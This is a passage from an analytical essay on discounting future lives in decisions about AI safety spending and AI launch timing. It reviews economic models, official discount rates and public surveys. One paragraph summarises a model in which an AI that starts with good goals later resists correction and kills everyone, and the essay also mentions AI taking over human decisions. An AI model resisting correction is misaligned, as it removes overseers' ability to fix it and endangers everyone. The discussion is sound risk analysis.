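| 2% | US from 2023 to 2025 | 2.0 | 0.42% |

The discount rates in this table convert future money into present money, and most of the conversion has nothing to do with how much anyone's welfare matters. No government has decided that all later generations together count for no more than people alive today, although an analyst could read the table that way.

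The old British rate of 3.5% included two percentage points because future people were expected to be richer, which is not a reason to give their survival less weight. The part that discounts welfare itself is 0.5%, which gives a multiplier of 5.7 and a break-even probability of 0.15%. Using the full rate to discount survival therefore makes the break-even probability nearly four times too high by the Treasury's own assumptions.

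This autumn's cut in the discount rate shows the same thing. Misapplying it would raise the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.6, or to 1.7 if the whole proposed standard schedule were used and its last rate continued forever. The multiplier doesn't change when the cut is applied properly, because Freeman and Groom left pure time preference at 0.5%. Their standard rate is lower mainly because they subtract half a percentage point for severe slumps. The growth term hardly changes, since the higher elasticity offsets most of the effect of slower growth.

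The American rates can't be split into components in this way, since they come from market returns and contain no official estimate of pure time preference. If consumption grows at 2% and the elasticity is 1, subtracting growth from the 3% rate leaves 1% and a multiplier of 3.2, while subtracting it from the 2023 rate leaves zero and a multiplier with no upper limit. The one-point difference between the two administrations' rates would then determine whether the future has a finite value, although it changed the required cut in risk by only a tenth when applied to the wait. Neither administration was trying to answer that question. Subtracting growth from the 7% rate makes even less sense, because the return on private capital also includes compensation for risk and money that goes to taxes.

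Freeman and Groom don't think a standard rate suits decisions this large. They recommend a separate welfare analysis for the biggest and longest-lasting projects, and point out that some of these could affect the economy's growth rate. They also advise against ordinary discounting for irreversible environmental losses such as extinction.

### The rising money value of a life

Cost-benefit analysis requires a money value for lives, but officials can let that value rise as people become richer.

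Richer people will pay more for the same reduction in their risk of death, since each dollar they give up costs them less welfare. Let $W$ be the welfare value of saving a life, and let $c_t$ be consumption per head in year $t$. With elasticity $\eta$, an extra dollar in that year adds welfare of $c_t^{-\eta}$, so the money value of the life is

$$\frac{W}{c_t^{-\eta}} = W\,c_t^{\,\eta}$$

If consumption grows at rate $g$ and $W$ stays the same, this money value grows at $\eta g$. In its simplest form, the social discount rate is $\rho + \eta g$, where $\rho$ is pure time preference. The two growth terms cancel, so the present value of a life saved in year $t$ falls only at rate $\rho$.

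Britain's separate health rate of 1.5% was a shortcut that took 2 points off the 3.5% rate instead of raising the value of health by 2% a year. The two methods give almost the same answer, so Freeman and Groom say that switching to the second needn't change any appraisal much. In the United States, Shulman and Thornley note that the Environmental Protection Agency's central value of a statistical life for 2021, about $12.2 million, includes an adjustment for growth in real incomes. But their calculation applies a flat $7 million to deaths in 2035. If that value rose by 2% a year, the required cut in risk would fall from 0.062 to 0.051 points at a 7% discount rate and from 0.042 to 0.035 points at 3%. At a 2% discount rate, the rise would completely offset the discounting.

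The offset may not be exact in practice. Under the review's assumptions, the growth term is 1.25 × 1.5%, or about 1.9% a year. If the value of a life rose only in proportion to income, it would grow by 1.5% a year, leaving about 0.4 percentage points of the growth term. More would remain if people's willingness to pay rises more slowly than their incomes. Freeman and Groom accept 2% a year as a possible default for health, but want the Treasury to estimate the relationship properly. There is also a reason to expect a faster rise, since the derivation holds $W$ constant, but $W$ grows if higher incomes make a year of life better.

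Some health economists doubt that we can infer much about health from people's preferences about money. Hayden Holmes, in a discussion reproduced in the York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, points out that nobody can save health, and that many people would accept slightly worse health now for better health in old age. That counts against assuming that people always want benefits early, but we can't infer from it how to weigh one person's life against another's.

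### The old allowance for catastrophe

The 1% for catastrophic risk in the old British rate creates a different problem. Freeman and Groom say it covered existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities".

An allowance for catastrophic risk in the discount rate is roughly right for a bridge, because the bridge may become useless or there may be nobody left to cross it. For a programme to prevent an AI catastrophe, any part of the allowance that reflects AI risk counts that risk twice, first as the danger the programme reduces and again as a reason to discount the benefit of reducing it.

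Over the ten-year wait, removing the whole allowance would lower the required cut in risk by about a tenth. The allowance matters much more for people who live after that, because a yearly rate keeps reducing the value of later lives after the danger has passed. At 1% a year, people living a century from now get 37% of full weight, and those living three centuries from now get 5%.

With the allowance included, the part of the old rate that isn't about growth is 1.5%, which gives a multiplier of 2.4. How much of the allowance should go depends on how much of it was AI risk:

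| Part of the 1% that is AI risk | Remaining rate on life-years | Multiplier | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.4 | 0.35% |
| A fifth | 1.3% | 2.6 | 0.32% |
| All of it | 0.5% | 5.7 | 0.15% |

The guidance never gave the proportions, so an analyst can't make the correction from the official figures. The other components don't belong in a discount rate for lives either. New technology can make a power station obsolete but not a person, and a person's ordinary risk of dying is already included in their life expectancy.

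Freeman and Groom recommend keeping the 1% but justifying it instead as a premium for projects that pay off mainly when the economy is doing well. They would handle obsolescence within a project's own costs and benefits and leave individual mortality out of the rate, which would remove the double count. The possibility of disaster would then lower the underlying rate, because they subtract half a point for severe slumps. The old allowance made the future count for less because it might never arrive, whereas this adjustment gives future resources more weight because people might be poor. Only the reasoning behind the old allowance applies to extinction, and only to dangers that the programme leaves in place.

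### Whether governments discount lives or money

American lawyers argued about discounting future lives before anyone applied it to AI. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of a ban on asbestos products, partly because of how the Environmental Protection Agency had calculated the benefits. The judges held that an agency that discounts costs should also discount lives saved, and should do so from the date of injury rather than the date of exposure. For a cancer that appears thirty years after exposure, this reduces the benefit of preventing it to 41% of its undiscounted value at a 3% rate and to 13% at 7%.

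Richard Revesz (1999), in *Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives*, argues that this debate confused two problems. The first is harm that appears later in the same person's life, as when someone breathes in asbestos today and falls ill in thirty years. Revesz accepts discounting in this case, because that person may well care less about a later death than an early one. He thinks, however, that agencies started from values of life that were too low, because they took them from workplace accidents and ignored both rising incomes and people's particular dread of cancer. The second problem is harm to people not yet born, where discounting compares one person's life with another's, which Revesz considers ethically unjustified.

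Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell (2007) reply, in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, that agencies discount money rather than lives. The money is the amount people would pay to avoid small risks, and money is worth less later than it is now, whoever owns it. They agree with Revesz that no generation matters more than another, but they don't think refusing to discount is a good way to act on this. A costly rule that saves future lives might leave future people worse off than a cheaper rule combined with an invested fund. They would treat what we owe later generations as a separate question.

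Circular A-4 adds a practical argument for discounting health benefits. If officials discounted costs but not lives, any programme would look better if they postponed it. At a 3% rate, a $1 million programme that saves one life costs the equivalent of $971,000 if it starts next year, and still saves one life, so officials would always wait. The argument assumes that the same lives will still be there to save, but a programme that starts in 2036 could not prevent an AI catastrophe in 2035.

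For people alive today, the two sides largely agree. Someone who might die in an AI catastrophe in ten years is in much the same position as the asbestos worker, so it is fair to discount what she would pay for protection, provided the value also rises with her income. The disagreement over later generations is harder to apply to extinction. Sunstein and Rowell's argument depends on converting what a future person would pay to avoid a risk into today's money. If extinction prevents her from ever existing, there is no payment to convert. Their alternative of investing money for later generations also fails, because nobody would be left to receive it. Revesz's objection concerns harm to people who will live, so it doesn't establish that failing to create people is a loss. Someone who does count it as a loss has to choose a weight on moral grounds, and an official discount rate for money can't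 supply it.

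## When the choice is whether to build advanced AI

When the only cost of safety is money, giving later generations more weight always lowers the break-even probability. But refusing to build advanced AI, or delaying it, can also hurt later generations, because the technology might have made them far richer or let them live far longer. Giving them more weight can then raise the risk worth accepting.

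Let $W$ be the value of the future without advanced AI, and $B$ the extra value if people build it and it goes well. If it goes badly, everyone dies. With a probability $p$ of extinction, building AI is better than never building it when $(1-p)(W+B) > W$, which means

$$p < \frac{B}{W+B}$$

The right-hand side is the tolerated risk. More weight on the future raises both $W$ and $B$, and the tolerated risk rises only if $B$ grows by a larger proportion than $W$. If AI made every year of life 50% better for everyone who ever lives, $B$ would be half of $W$, and the tolerated risk would be one in three whether we count only people alive today or a hundred trillion successors as well. More weight on successors would lower the tolerated risk if only people alive today benefited, and raise it if each generation gained more than the one before.

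### Growth with and without a ceiling

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner choosing between two worlds to maximise total human welfare. In one, people keep making the important decisions, AI poses no risk of extinction, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over those decisions and growth rises to 30% a year in their main example, but with some probability the AI's goals conflict with human survival and everyone dies at once.

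The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, welfare at any one time has a ceiling. For both cases, the table shows the risk of immediate extinction that the planner would tolerate. It also shows the earliest extinction date the planner would accept if AI served people well at first but was certain to kill everyone later.

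| Yearly discount rate | Tolerated immediate risk, log utility | Tolerated immediate risk, risk aversion 1.5 | Earliest acceptable extinction, log utility | Earliest acceptable extinction, risk aversion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 267 years | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 85 years | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 42 years | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 30 years | 118 years |

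(The paper's text once prints the 3% figure for risk aversion 1.5 as 0.0028%. The entry in its table is a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

With log utility, a more patient planner tolerates more risk. Consumption doubles about every two years in the fast world and every forty years in the slow one, so the gap in welfare keeps widening, and that gap matters more to a planner who cares more about remote centuries. As the discount rate approaches zero, the tolerated risk approaches 94%. These figures also depend on very fast growth. If AI raised growth to only 5% a year, the planner with a 3% discount rate would tolerate a risk of 9% instead of 45%.

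If welfare has a ceiling, a more patient planner is more cautious. Both worlds approach the same ceiling, and the fast one gets there sooner, which matters little to someone who values all later centuries almost equally. Growiec and Prettner say that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. That is true in their case with log utility, but mostly false in the case they prefer.

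Their very low figures for risk aversion of 1.5 depend a lot on measuring consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum. A starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence reproduces their published results. That looks like American consumption in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar a year. People who start at that level are already within half a percent of maximum utility, so AI can hardly improve their lives. This starting level also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $20 million, while Jones uses the value of a statistical life to put it at about six years of consumption.

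If we lower only the starting level, until a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the tolerated risk is 16% at discount rates of 5% and 3%, 12% at 1%, and 4% at 0.2%. Patience still lowers the tolerated risk, but it would no longer be true that the planner rejects AI in nearly every realistic case.

### Late extinction and late launches

In both of the table's columns on delayed extinction, a more patient planner is less willing to build AI. The benefits all come before the extinction and the losses all come after it, so a planner who gives the later period more weight requires a later extinction date to accept AI. With log utility, the planner who would accept an 88% risk of immediate extinction for the sake of growth would refuse to build AI if it were certain to cause extinction in 250 years.

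Growiec and Prettner also consider AI that starts out with good goals but may resist correction when circumstances change. They assume that such resistance would kill everyone after 50 years, and they add a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction. With risk aversion of 1.5, the tolerated probability of the later disaster is 3.3% at a discount rate of 5%, 1.2% at 3%, and 0.08% at 0.2%.

Their planner must build AI now or never. But suppose that waiting ten years would make it completely safe. In their log case, with a discount rate $d$, the tolerated risk of building now is then

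$$\text{tolerated risk if the alternative is never} \times \left(1-e^{-10d}\right)$$

At 5% this gives 13%, at 3% it gives 12%, at 1% it gives 6.6%, and at 0.2% it gives 1.7%. So even with log utility, patience now makes the planner much more cautious. Waiting means losing ten years of fast growth, which is a smaller share of the total when later centuries count for more. The bold figures in the table therefore apply only if humanity has a single chance to build AI. That seems unlikely, although a pause might fail or never end.

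### Paying to remove the risk

When the planner can give up consumption to reduce the risk, the same model gives the pattern familiar from safety spending, with larger sacrifices at lower discount rates. Growiec and Prettner suppose that nobody can stop AI development and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With log utility and 30% growth, the share is 81% at a discount rate of 5%, 87% at 3%, 98% at 1%, and practically 100% at 0.2%.

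At a 3% rate, the planner would give up 92% to avoid certain extinction a century after the takeover. The planner would still give up about a quarter to avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction followed by a 1% risk 50 years later. Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity is investing far too little in AI safety.

These shares aren't comparable with shares of today's GDP, because they are shares of consumption that grows by 30% a year. Someone who gives up 87% of that consumption returns to today's standard of living within seven years. The figures also give the value of removing the whole risk, which actual spending might not achieve.

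### What longer lives do to the answer

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, considers longer lives as a possible benefit of advanced AI, in addition to growth.

Jones's first model leaves them out. People can run a powerful AI for as long as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached. Let $v$ be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

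$$1\% \times v \le 10\%$$

so people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. It's now worth about six. With log utility, $v$ rises so slowly that reaching ten takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. That means 40 years of AI and a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, a 57% increase is enough, and people stop after four and a half years with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2%, the AI would not be worth switching on in either case.

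The discount rate and the number of people don't appear in this condition. Extinction would eliminate everyone's future years, and growth would improve those same years, so any weight on later people multiplies both sides equally and leaves the answer unchanged, whether the multiplier is 1 or 1,000.

In the second model, growth is 2% without AI, and society faces the whole extinction risk at once when it adopts the technology. With risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth from AI, society would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, that limit rises to 29%. The increase is large because additional wealth is worth less as people get richer, while longer lives are the same kind of good that extinction takes away.

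Jones then lowers the discount rate in an extreme case where AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The rates below equal time preference minus the birth rate, which is why one is negative. Risk aversion is again 2.

| | Rate of 1% | Rate of −0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't change the death rate | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| AI halves the death rate | 30% | 91% |

So a more patient planner accepts less risk if AI brings only wealth, but far more if it also lengthens lives. The 91% figure depends on the odd assumption that births continue at the same rate while deaths halve, so the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. At a very low discount rate, that extra growth makes the future about eleven times as valuable.

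Jones checks this by fixing the number of births each year and dropping discounting. Doubling the lifespan then doubles the population, and the tolerated risk is 50%. Someone who cared only about average welfare would accept no risk, since a larger population adds nothing on that view.

Like Growiec and Prettner, Jones compares building AI now with never building it. If people could get the same longer lives a decade later and more safely, someone who doesn't discount would lose only ten years of benefits out of an enormous future, so they would have almost no reason to take even a 1% risk to avoid the wait. Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk can fall no further may be optimal, and that the calculations apply from then on.

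Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's first model in this direction. If the economy grows by 2% a year while the AI is off, the best length of time to run it falls, in one case from 37 years to 15. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly extinction risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raises welfare only when extra consumption keeps much of its value for the rich, and even then the planner must have a low discount rate or the pause must achieve the larger cut. Lower discount rates favour longer pauses. (Houlden later found that an error in the code had hidden some cases where pausing was best.)

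### Bostrom's patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also focuses on longer lives, but counts only people who already exist. He compares humanity, which loses about 170,000 people every day, to a patient whose disease will be fatal without a risky operation.

In the simplest version, a successful launch of superintelligent AI raises the average remaining life of people alive today from 40 years to about 1,400, and a failed launch kills everyone. Launching immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching if the risk of extinction is below 97.1%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the limit would be 33.3%.

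A more realistic version allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom gives the best launch date, and from it we can work out how low the risk must be before people should launch at once:

$$\frac{h_0-h_1}{h_0+s+d}$$

Here $h_0$ is today's yearly chance of dying, 1 in 40, and $h_1$ is the yearly chance after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The extinction risk shrinks at rate $s$, and $d$ is the discount rate on people's own future years. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, $s$ is 0.105. Without discounting, people should launch once the risk falls to 18.6%. If it starts at 20%, they wait eight months, and if it starts at 50%, they wait a little over nine years.

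A discount rate of 3% lowers the limit to 15.1% and lengthens those waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. Discounting makes the extra centuries of life less valuable but hardly changes the loss from dying soon, so it favours caution. The effect reverses if life after AI is much better as well as longer. When each year is twice as good, discounting at 3% raises the limit from 18.9% to 24.7%, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

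This discounting applies within people's own lives, so someone who discounts their own old age less may want AI sooner. Discounting later generations less is instead a reason to wait.

Bostrom allows that safety research may go faster once there is a finished system to study. His practical advice is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He doesn't consider the models enough to support any policy, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He also cites his 2003 argument that, if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

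### Adding successors to the patient

A small example shows how much the restriction to existing people matters. Suppose a successful launch gives the average living person 60 more years of life instead of 40, and that waiting ten years would remove all risk from the launch. With a yearly chance of dying of 1 in 40, about 22% of people alive today will die during the wait. Each of them misses 20 extra years, so the average loss is 4.4 years out of 60. Launching immediately is better for people alive today only if the risk of extinction is below 4.4/60, or 7.4%.

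Now count their successors. They get safe AI if humanity waits and never live if the launch goes wrong, so waiting costs them nothing and extinction costs them everything. The loss from waiting is still 4.4 years per living person, but the loss from extinction is now $60m$ years, where $m$ is the multiplier:

$$\text{acceptable risk} = \frac{4.4}{60\,m}$$

This is the break-even formula for safety spending, with years of life in place of money. We can extend Bostrom's timing formula in the same way. Without discounting, the risk at which people should launch at once becomes $(h_0-h_1)/(h_0+s\,m)$.

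| Multiplier | Acceptable risk if ten years makes AI safe | Acceptable risk if safety research cuts it by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| 3.5 | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 0.74% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.23% |

The multiplier here compares everyone with only the people alive today, after a successful launch, so it may be lower than the figures for ordinary lifespans. If people alive today and everyone born in the next century each had 1,400 years ahead of them, counting births over that century would give a multiplier of about 2.25, instead of 3.5 with ordinary lifespans.

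Giving later generations even a small weight can therefore greatly reduce the acceptable risk, but only if the future population is very large. In the ten-year example, a weight of 1% on 100 trillion successors reduces the acceptable risk from 7.4% to roughly 0.03%, while a weight of 10% on the life-years of the coming century reduces it only to about 6.4%.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could, more generally, stand for the expected share of the population that dies. When only existing people count, a 30% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a random 30%. But in the second case the survivors can have children and rebuild. Anyone who values that must think the first case is worse, however little weight they give to later people. Jones also treats the two risks as equivalent, but concedes that many people would disagree and might therefore tolerate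 less risk.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that his own concern for future generations has no place in Bostrom's analysis. Bostrom does discuss people who care about others, and suggests that the effects roughly cancel, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want faster progress for their grandparents. But he considers only concern for people who are already alive, and no opposing group offsets the people who want humanity to continue.

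Häggström also doubts that most people would accept a large risk of everyone's death for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. That requirement would apply even with a multiplier of 1, because it concerns who may take the risk, not how large the loss would be.

The table assumes that successors lose nothing from a delay, which may make waiting look better than it is. Suppose other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that safe AI would remove. A ten-year delay would then carry about a 1% chance of extinction, and the acceptable risk from AI could not fall below about 1%, however large the multiplier. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI might raise these other risks instead, for example by designing deadly pathogens, and they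 think misaligned AI is a far greater threat than all of them.

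## What surveys show about the weight people give the future

The weights so far came from moral arguments, economic models and official manuals. Researchers have also asked the public and experts on discounting how much later lives should count. The answers matter most to anyone who, like Shulman and Thornley, wants a policy that voters would accept. But a majority can be wrong, as Parfit argued, so surveys can't settle what future people's lives are worth.

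### Lives now or lives later

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports on telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. In a typical question, pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes, one that would save the 100 and one that would save the 200. In most of the surveys, the interviewer then changed the number of later lives and asked again, to narrow down the number at which the respondent would switch programmes.

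The median respondent's switching point rose with the delay, but the yearly rate it implies fell:

| Years from now | Later lives equal to one life today | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8% |

To get the last rate, suppose that the weight on a life shrinks at a constant yearly rate $d$. If 44 lives in 100 years equal one life today, then

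$$e^{100d} = 44, \qquad d = \frac{\ln 44}{100} = \frac{3.78}{100} = 3.8\%$$

(The paper's introduction gives 3.4%, which appears to be the mean of a curve fitted to the answers, not the median.)

In the constant population, a rate of 3.8% gives a multiplier of about 1.5, and the running example breaks even at 0.57%. The falling rates in the table also give about 1.5 if the weight keeps shrinking after the first century, which the surveys didn't cover. If the weight instead stayed at 1/44 for a million years, the multiplier would be at least several hundred.

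Responses varied widely around the median. 47% of respondents chose to save 100 lives today over 7,000 lives in a century, while about 10% would save fewer lives in the future over more lives today.

Many of those who always chose to save lives now did so for reasons other than how much they valued later lives. In the Washington survey, 31% of them expected better technology to save future people anyway, and another 15% said the future was uncertain. Both are reasons to doubt that the later deaths will happen, or that the programme will prevent them. Cropper and colleagues concede that the people who mentioned technology may not have answered the intended question. The implied discount rates are therefore probably too high as measures of pure time preference.

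The answers also don't fit well with the argument from kinship. Over delays of 25 years or more, people with children under 18 at home discounted future lives at an annual rate about 1.5 percentage points higher than other people did. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children. This kind of partiality gives extra weight to people who are already alive, and it is little evidence of how much weight people give their grandchildren.

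Swedish researchers estimated much higher discount rates by asking 850 people to choose between saving lives in their own generation and saving lives in later ones. The rates were 25% a year over 20 years, 12% over 50 years and 8% over 100 years. At 8%, one life today equals about 2,200 lives a century from now, fifty times the American figure, and the multiplier is only 1.2. But each person made an either-or choice and did not state a switching point, so the researchers had to infer the rates by fitting a curve to the answers. They also had to divide a fairly small sample among three time horizons.

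### The effect of the wording

A later experiment with 401 people compared seven ways of asking about present and future lives, and the results varied widely. Many of the formats showed no preference for the present generation. People favoured the present more when they chose between two programmes than when they had to fill in the number of future lives that would make the programmes equally good. This may be because a choice draws attention to which programme comes sooner, while filling in a number makes people compare the sizes of the benefits. The wording can also affect whether people think about how uncertain the future is.

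With only 401 participants and so many formats, no single result from that experiment is a good estimate of the public's discount rate. The differences between formats are harder to dismiss, especially since a telephone survey of about 1,700 people found a similar effect. Some respondents compared 100 lives today with a varying number of future lives, and others compared 100 future lives with a varying number of lives today. The two versions should give the same exchange rate, but the answers differed greatly.

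A government couldn't just look up the public's discount rate and use it, because different surveys give different multipliers. The American and Swedish choice questions give multipliers of 1.5 and 1.2. A format in which people treat all generations alike gives 2.5 if only life-years in the next century count, but the multiplier has no upper limit if the number of future life-years is unlimited.

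### What experts recommend

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and two co-authors, 2018) reports a survey of economists who had published on social discounting in leading journals. Of the 627 potential experts identified in 2014, 197 gave usable responses. The questionnaire asked, among other things, what "rate of societal pure time preference" an international organisation should use for public projects that affect later generations. The 180 answers to that item have a mean of 1.1%, a median of 0.5% and a maximum of 8%. The most common answer was zero, and 38% of the economists gave a figure between zero and Stern's 0.1%.

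The choice of average matters a great deal for extinction:

| Summary of the answers | Rate | Multiplier | Multiplier with an added extinction risk of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Median | 0.5% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Most common | 0% | no upper limit | 26 |

The last column may count some of the risk twice. Nesje, Drupp and their co-authors later compared the economists' written comments with philosophers' and found that both groups' most common reason for a rate above zero was the risk that society won't survive. One economist suggested about 0.2% for catastrophic risk. An expert who gives 0.5% may therefore believe that later welfare matters as much as ours but is less likely to exist.

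*Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* compares the two groups' answers to the same questionnaire. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues sent it to 46 philosophers who had written about discounting, and 29 replied. The philosophers' mean pure discount rate was 0.9%, close to the economists' 1.1%, but the philosophers' median was zero. Among the philosophers who gave a rate, 64% answered zero, compared with 25% of the economists.

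Only 15 philosophers gave any numbers, so the 64% is at most nine people. Nearly all the philosophers wrote comments, and many questioned the whole method of adding up discounted welfare. They weren't unanimous about time preference, and one thought it acceptable, and in many contexts required, to give more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us".

The agreement in the paper's title is mostly about the social discount rate, which applies to money. All but one of the philosophers and 77% of the economists would accept a rate of 2%. The climate dispute showed that people can agree on that rate and still disagree completely about the multiplier for extinction.

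The economists' survey has its own selection problems. Fewer than a third of those invited gave numbers, though several checks found no consistent bias in their recommended social discount rates. Some of those invited had only co-authored a relevant paper and might not consider themselves experts. Specialists in discounting also know how a rate affects a cost-benefit analysis, but they don't necessarily know whether later people count for less.

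### Extinction compared with near-extinction

The questions about saving lives concern people who will exist but die early. Extinction also prevents people from existing, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested how much people mind that in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They adapted one of Parfit's thought experiments to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

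We can turn the answer into a limit on the multiplier. If humanity recovers fully from the smaller catastrophe, the first difference is $0.8V$ and the second is $0.2V + F$, where $V$ is again the value of people alive today and $F$ that of future people. The second is greater when

$$F > 0.6V, \quad \text{or} \quad m > 1.6$$

In the British sample, 23% of those who answered thought the second difference was greater. The other 77% answered as though their multiplier were below 1.6, as did 81% of American respondents. A multiplier below 1.6 puts break-even in the running example above 0.52%.

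The calculation assumes a full recovery, which participants may have doubted. If the smaller catastrophe also reduced the future's value by 30%, the second difference would be greater only for multipliers above 2.5. Someone who counts life-years over the next century and expects survivors to spend most of it rebuilding could therefore choose the first difference without contradiction.

Other participants saw different versions of the outcomes. The table gives the share who found the second difference greater:

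| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survival leads to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The sterilisation version best isolates concern for people who never exist, because nobody dies early in it. If participants cared a lot about the absence of later generations, most should have found the step from 80% to 100% sterility the greater one. Most didn't, and the American figure of 29% isn't clearly different from the 19% in the first row. Some may have been thinking mainly of the distress of people who can't have children. A separate sample of 183 Americans rated whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better,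 and the average was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint.

Schubert and colleagues think the first row partly reflects a failure to consider the long term, and that people might find extinction uniquely bad if they thought about it more carefully. In support, they report that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to choose the second difference. That may be right, but the reminder gave considerations on only one side. A reminder of how billions of victims would suffer might have shifted answers the other way. The version with the better future also changed several things at once, since it guaranteed a recovery and told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

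The samples came from online panels, except for a smaller group of Oxford students. Without any prompt, 37% of the students chose the second difference, as did 24 of the 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. People who work on these risks therefore currently weigh extinction very differently from the taxpayers who would fund the work.

### What people say about priorities and spending

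Survey respondents still want to spend a great deal on preventing extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans in 2022 what share of global income should go to reducing extinction risks. The median answer was 11%.

That needn't imply much concern for future generations. The same group's median estimate of the risk was 5% over a century, or about 0.05% a year. With Jones's value of 180 years of consumption for a life, removing one year's risk entirely is worth about 9% of a year's income to people alive today. Spending 11% would then require a multiplier of only 1.2, or about 12 if the money removed just a tenth of the risk.

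Probably no one made such a calculation. The median participant believed the world already spends 2% of its income on the problem. That would be more than $2 trillion a year, about five times the total cost of the ten-year package that Shulman and Thornley describe.

Answers also change when people rank extinction risk against other problems. In the 2022 sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority". When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

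Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be to deserve top priority. The median was 30% in the United States and 40% in a sample of 143 people in China. These aren't break-even probabilities, because a programme can be worth its cost without being a government's top priority. The thresholds were also easy to change. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. That lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how participants divided resources between extinction risk and other issues. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change how they divided resources either.

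So people's priorities don't seem to follow from their stated probabilities and thresholds, and a multiplier worked out from one of those answers wouldn't predict the others. Explaining the low ranking would require knowing how much participants favoured people alive today over future people, which the researchers acknowledge they didn't closely examine.

Survey questions about AI safety get strong support, but they don't measure how much people would pay for it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters from opt-in online panels. It found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% said companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Respondents could agree without paying anything, and could do so purely to protect people alive today.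 The $100,000 per person that Jones uses for avoiding a 1% risk doesn't show what people would pay for AI safety either, because it comes from the official value of a statistical life rather than from asking anyone about AI, and it includes nothing for people born later.

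## Whether the choice of weight changes the verdict on spending

The weight given to future people affects a spending decision only if the probability of an AI catastrophe lies between the break-even thresholds for the different weights. The running example costs 1% of GDP a year for ten years and removes a tenth of the risk. Its thresholds range from 0.83%, when only people alive today count, down to about 0.03%.

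### The thresholds side by side

| Position | Multiplier | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 1 | 0.83% |
| A tenth of full weight, life-years in the next 100 years | 1.15 | 0.72% |
| 3% yearly rate | 1.6 | 0.52% |
| Half weight, life-years in the next 100 years | 1.75 | 0.48% |
| 1.5% yearly rate (Nordhaus in 2007) | 2.4 | 0.35% |
| 100-year horizon, life-years before the cut-off | 2.5 | 0.33% |
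| One extra generation (Jones) | 3 | 0.28% |
| 1% yearly rate | 3.2 | 0.26% |
| 100-year horizon, whole lives | 3.5 | 0.24% |
| 0.5% yearly rate | 5.7 | 0.15% |
| 1,000-year horizon, life-years before the cut-off | 25 | 0.033% |
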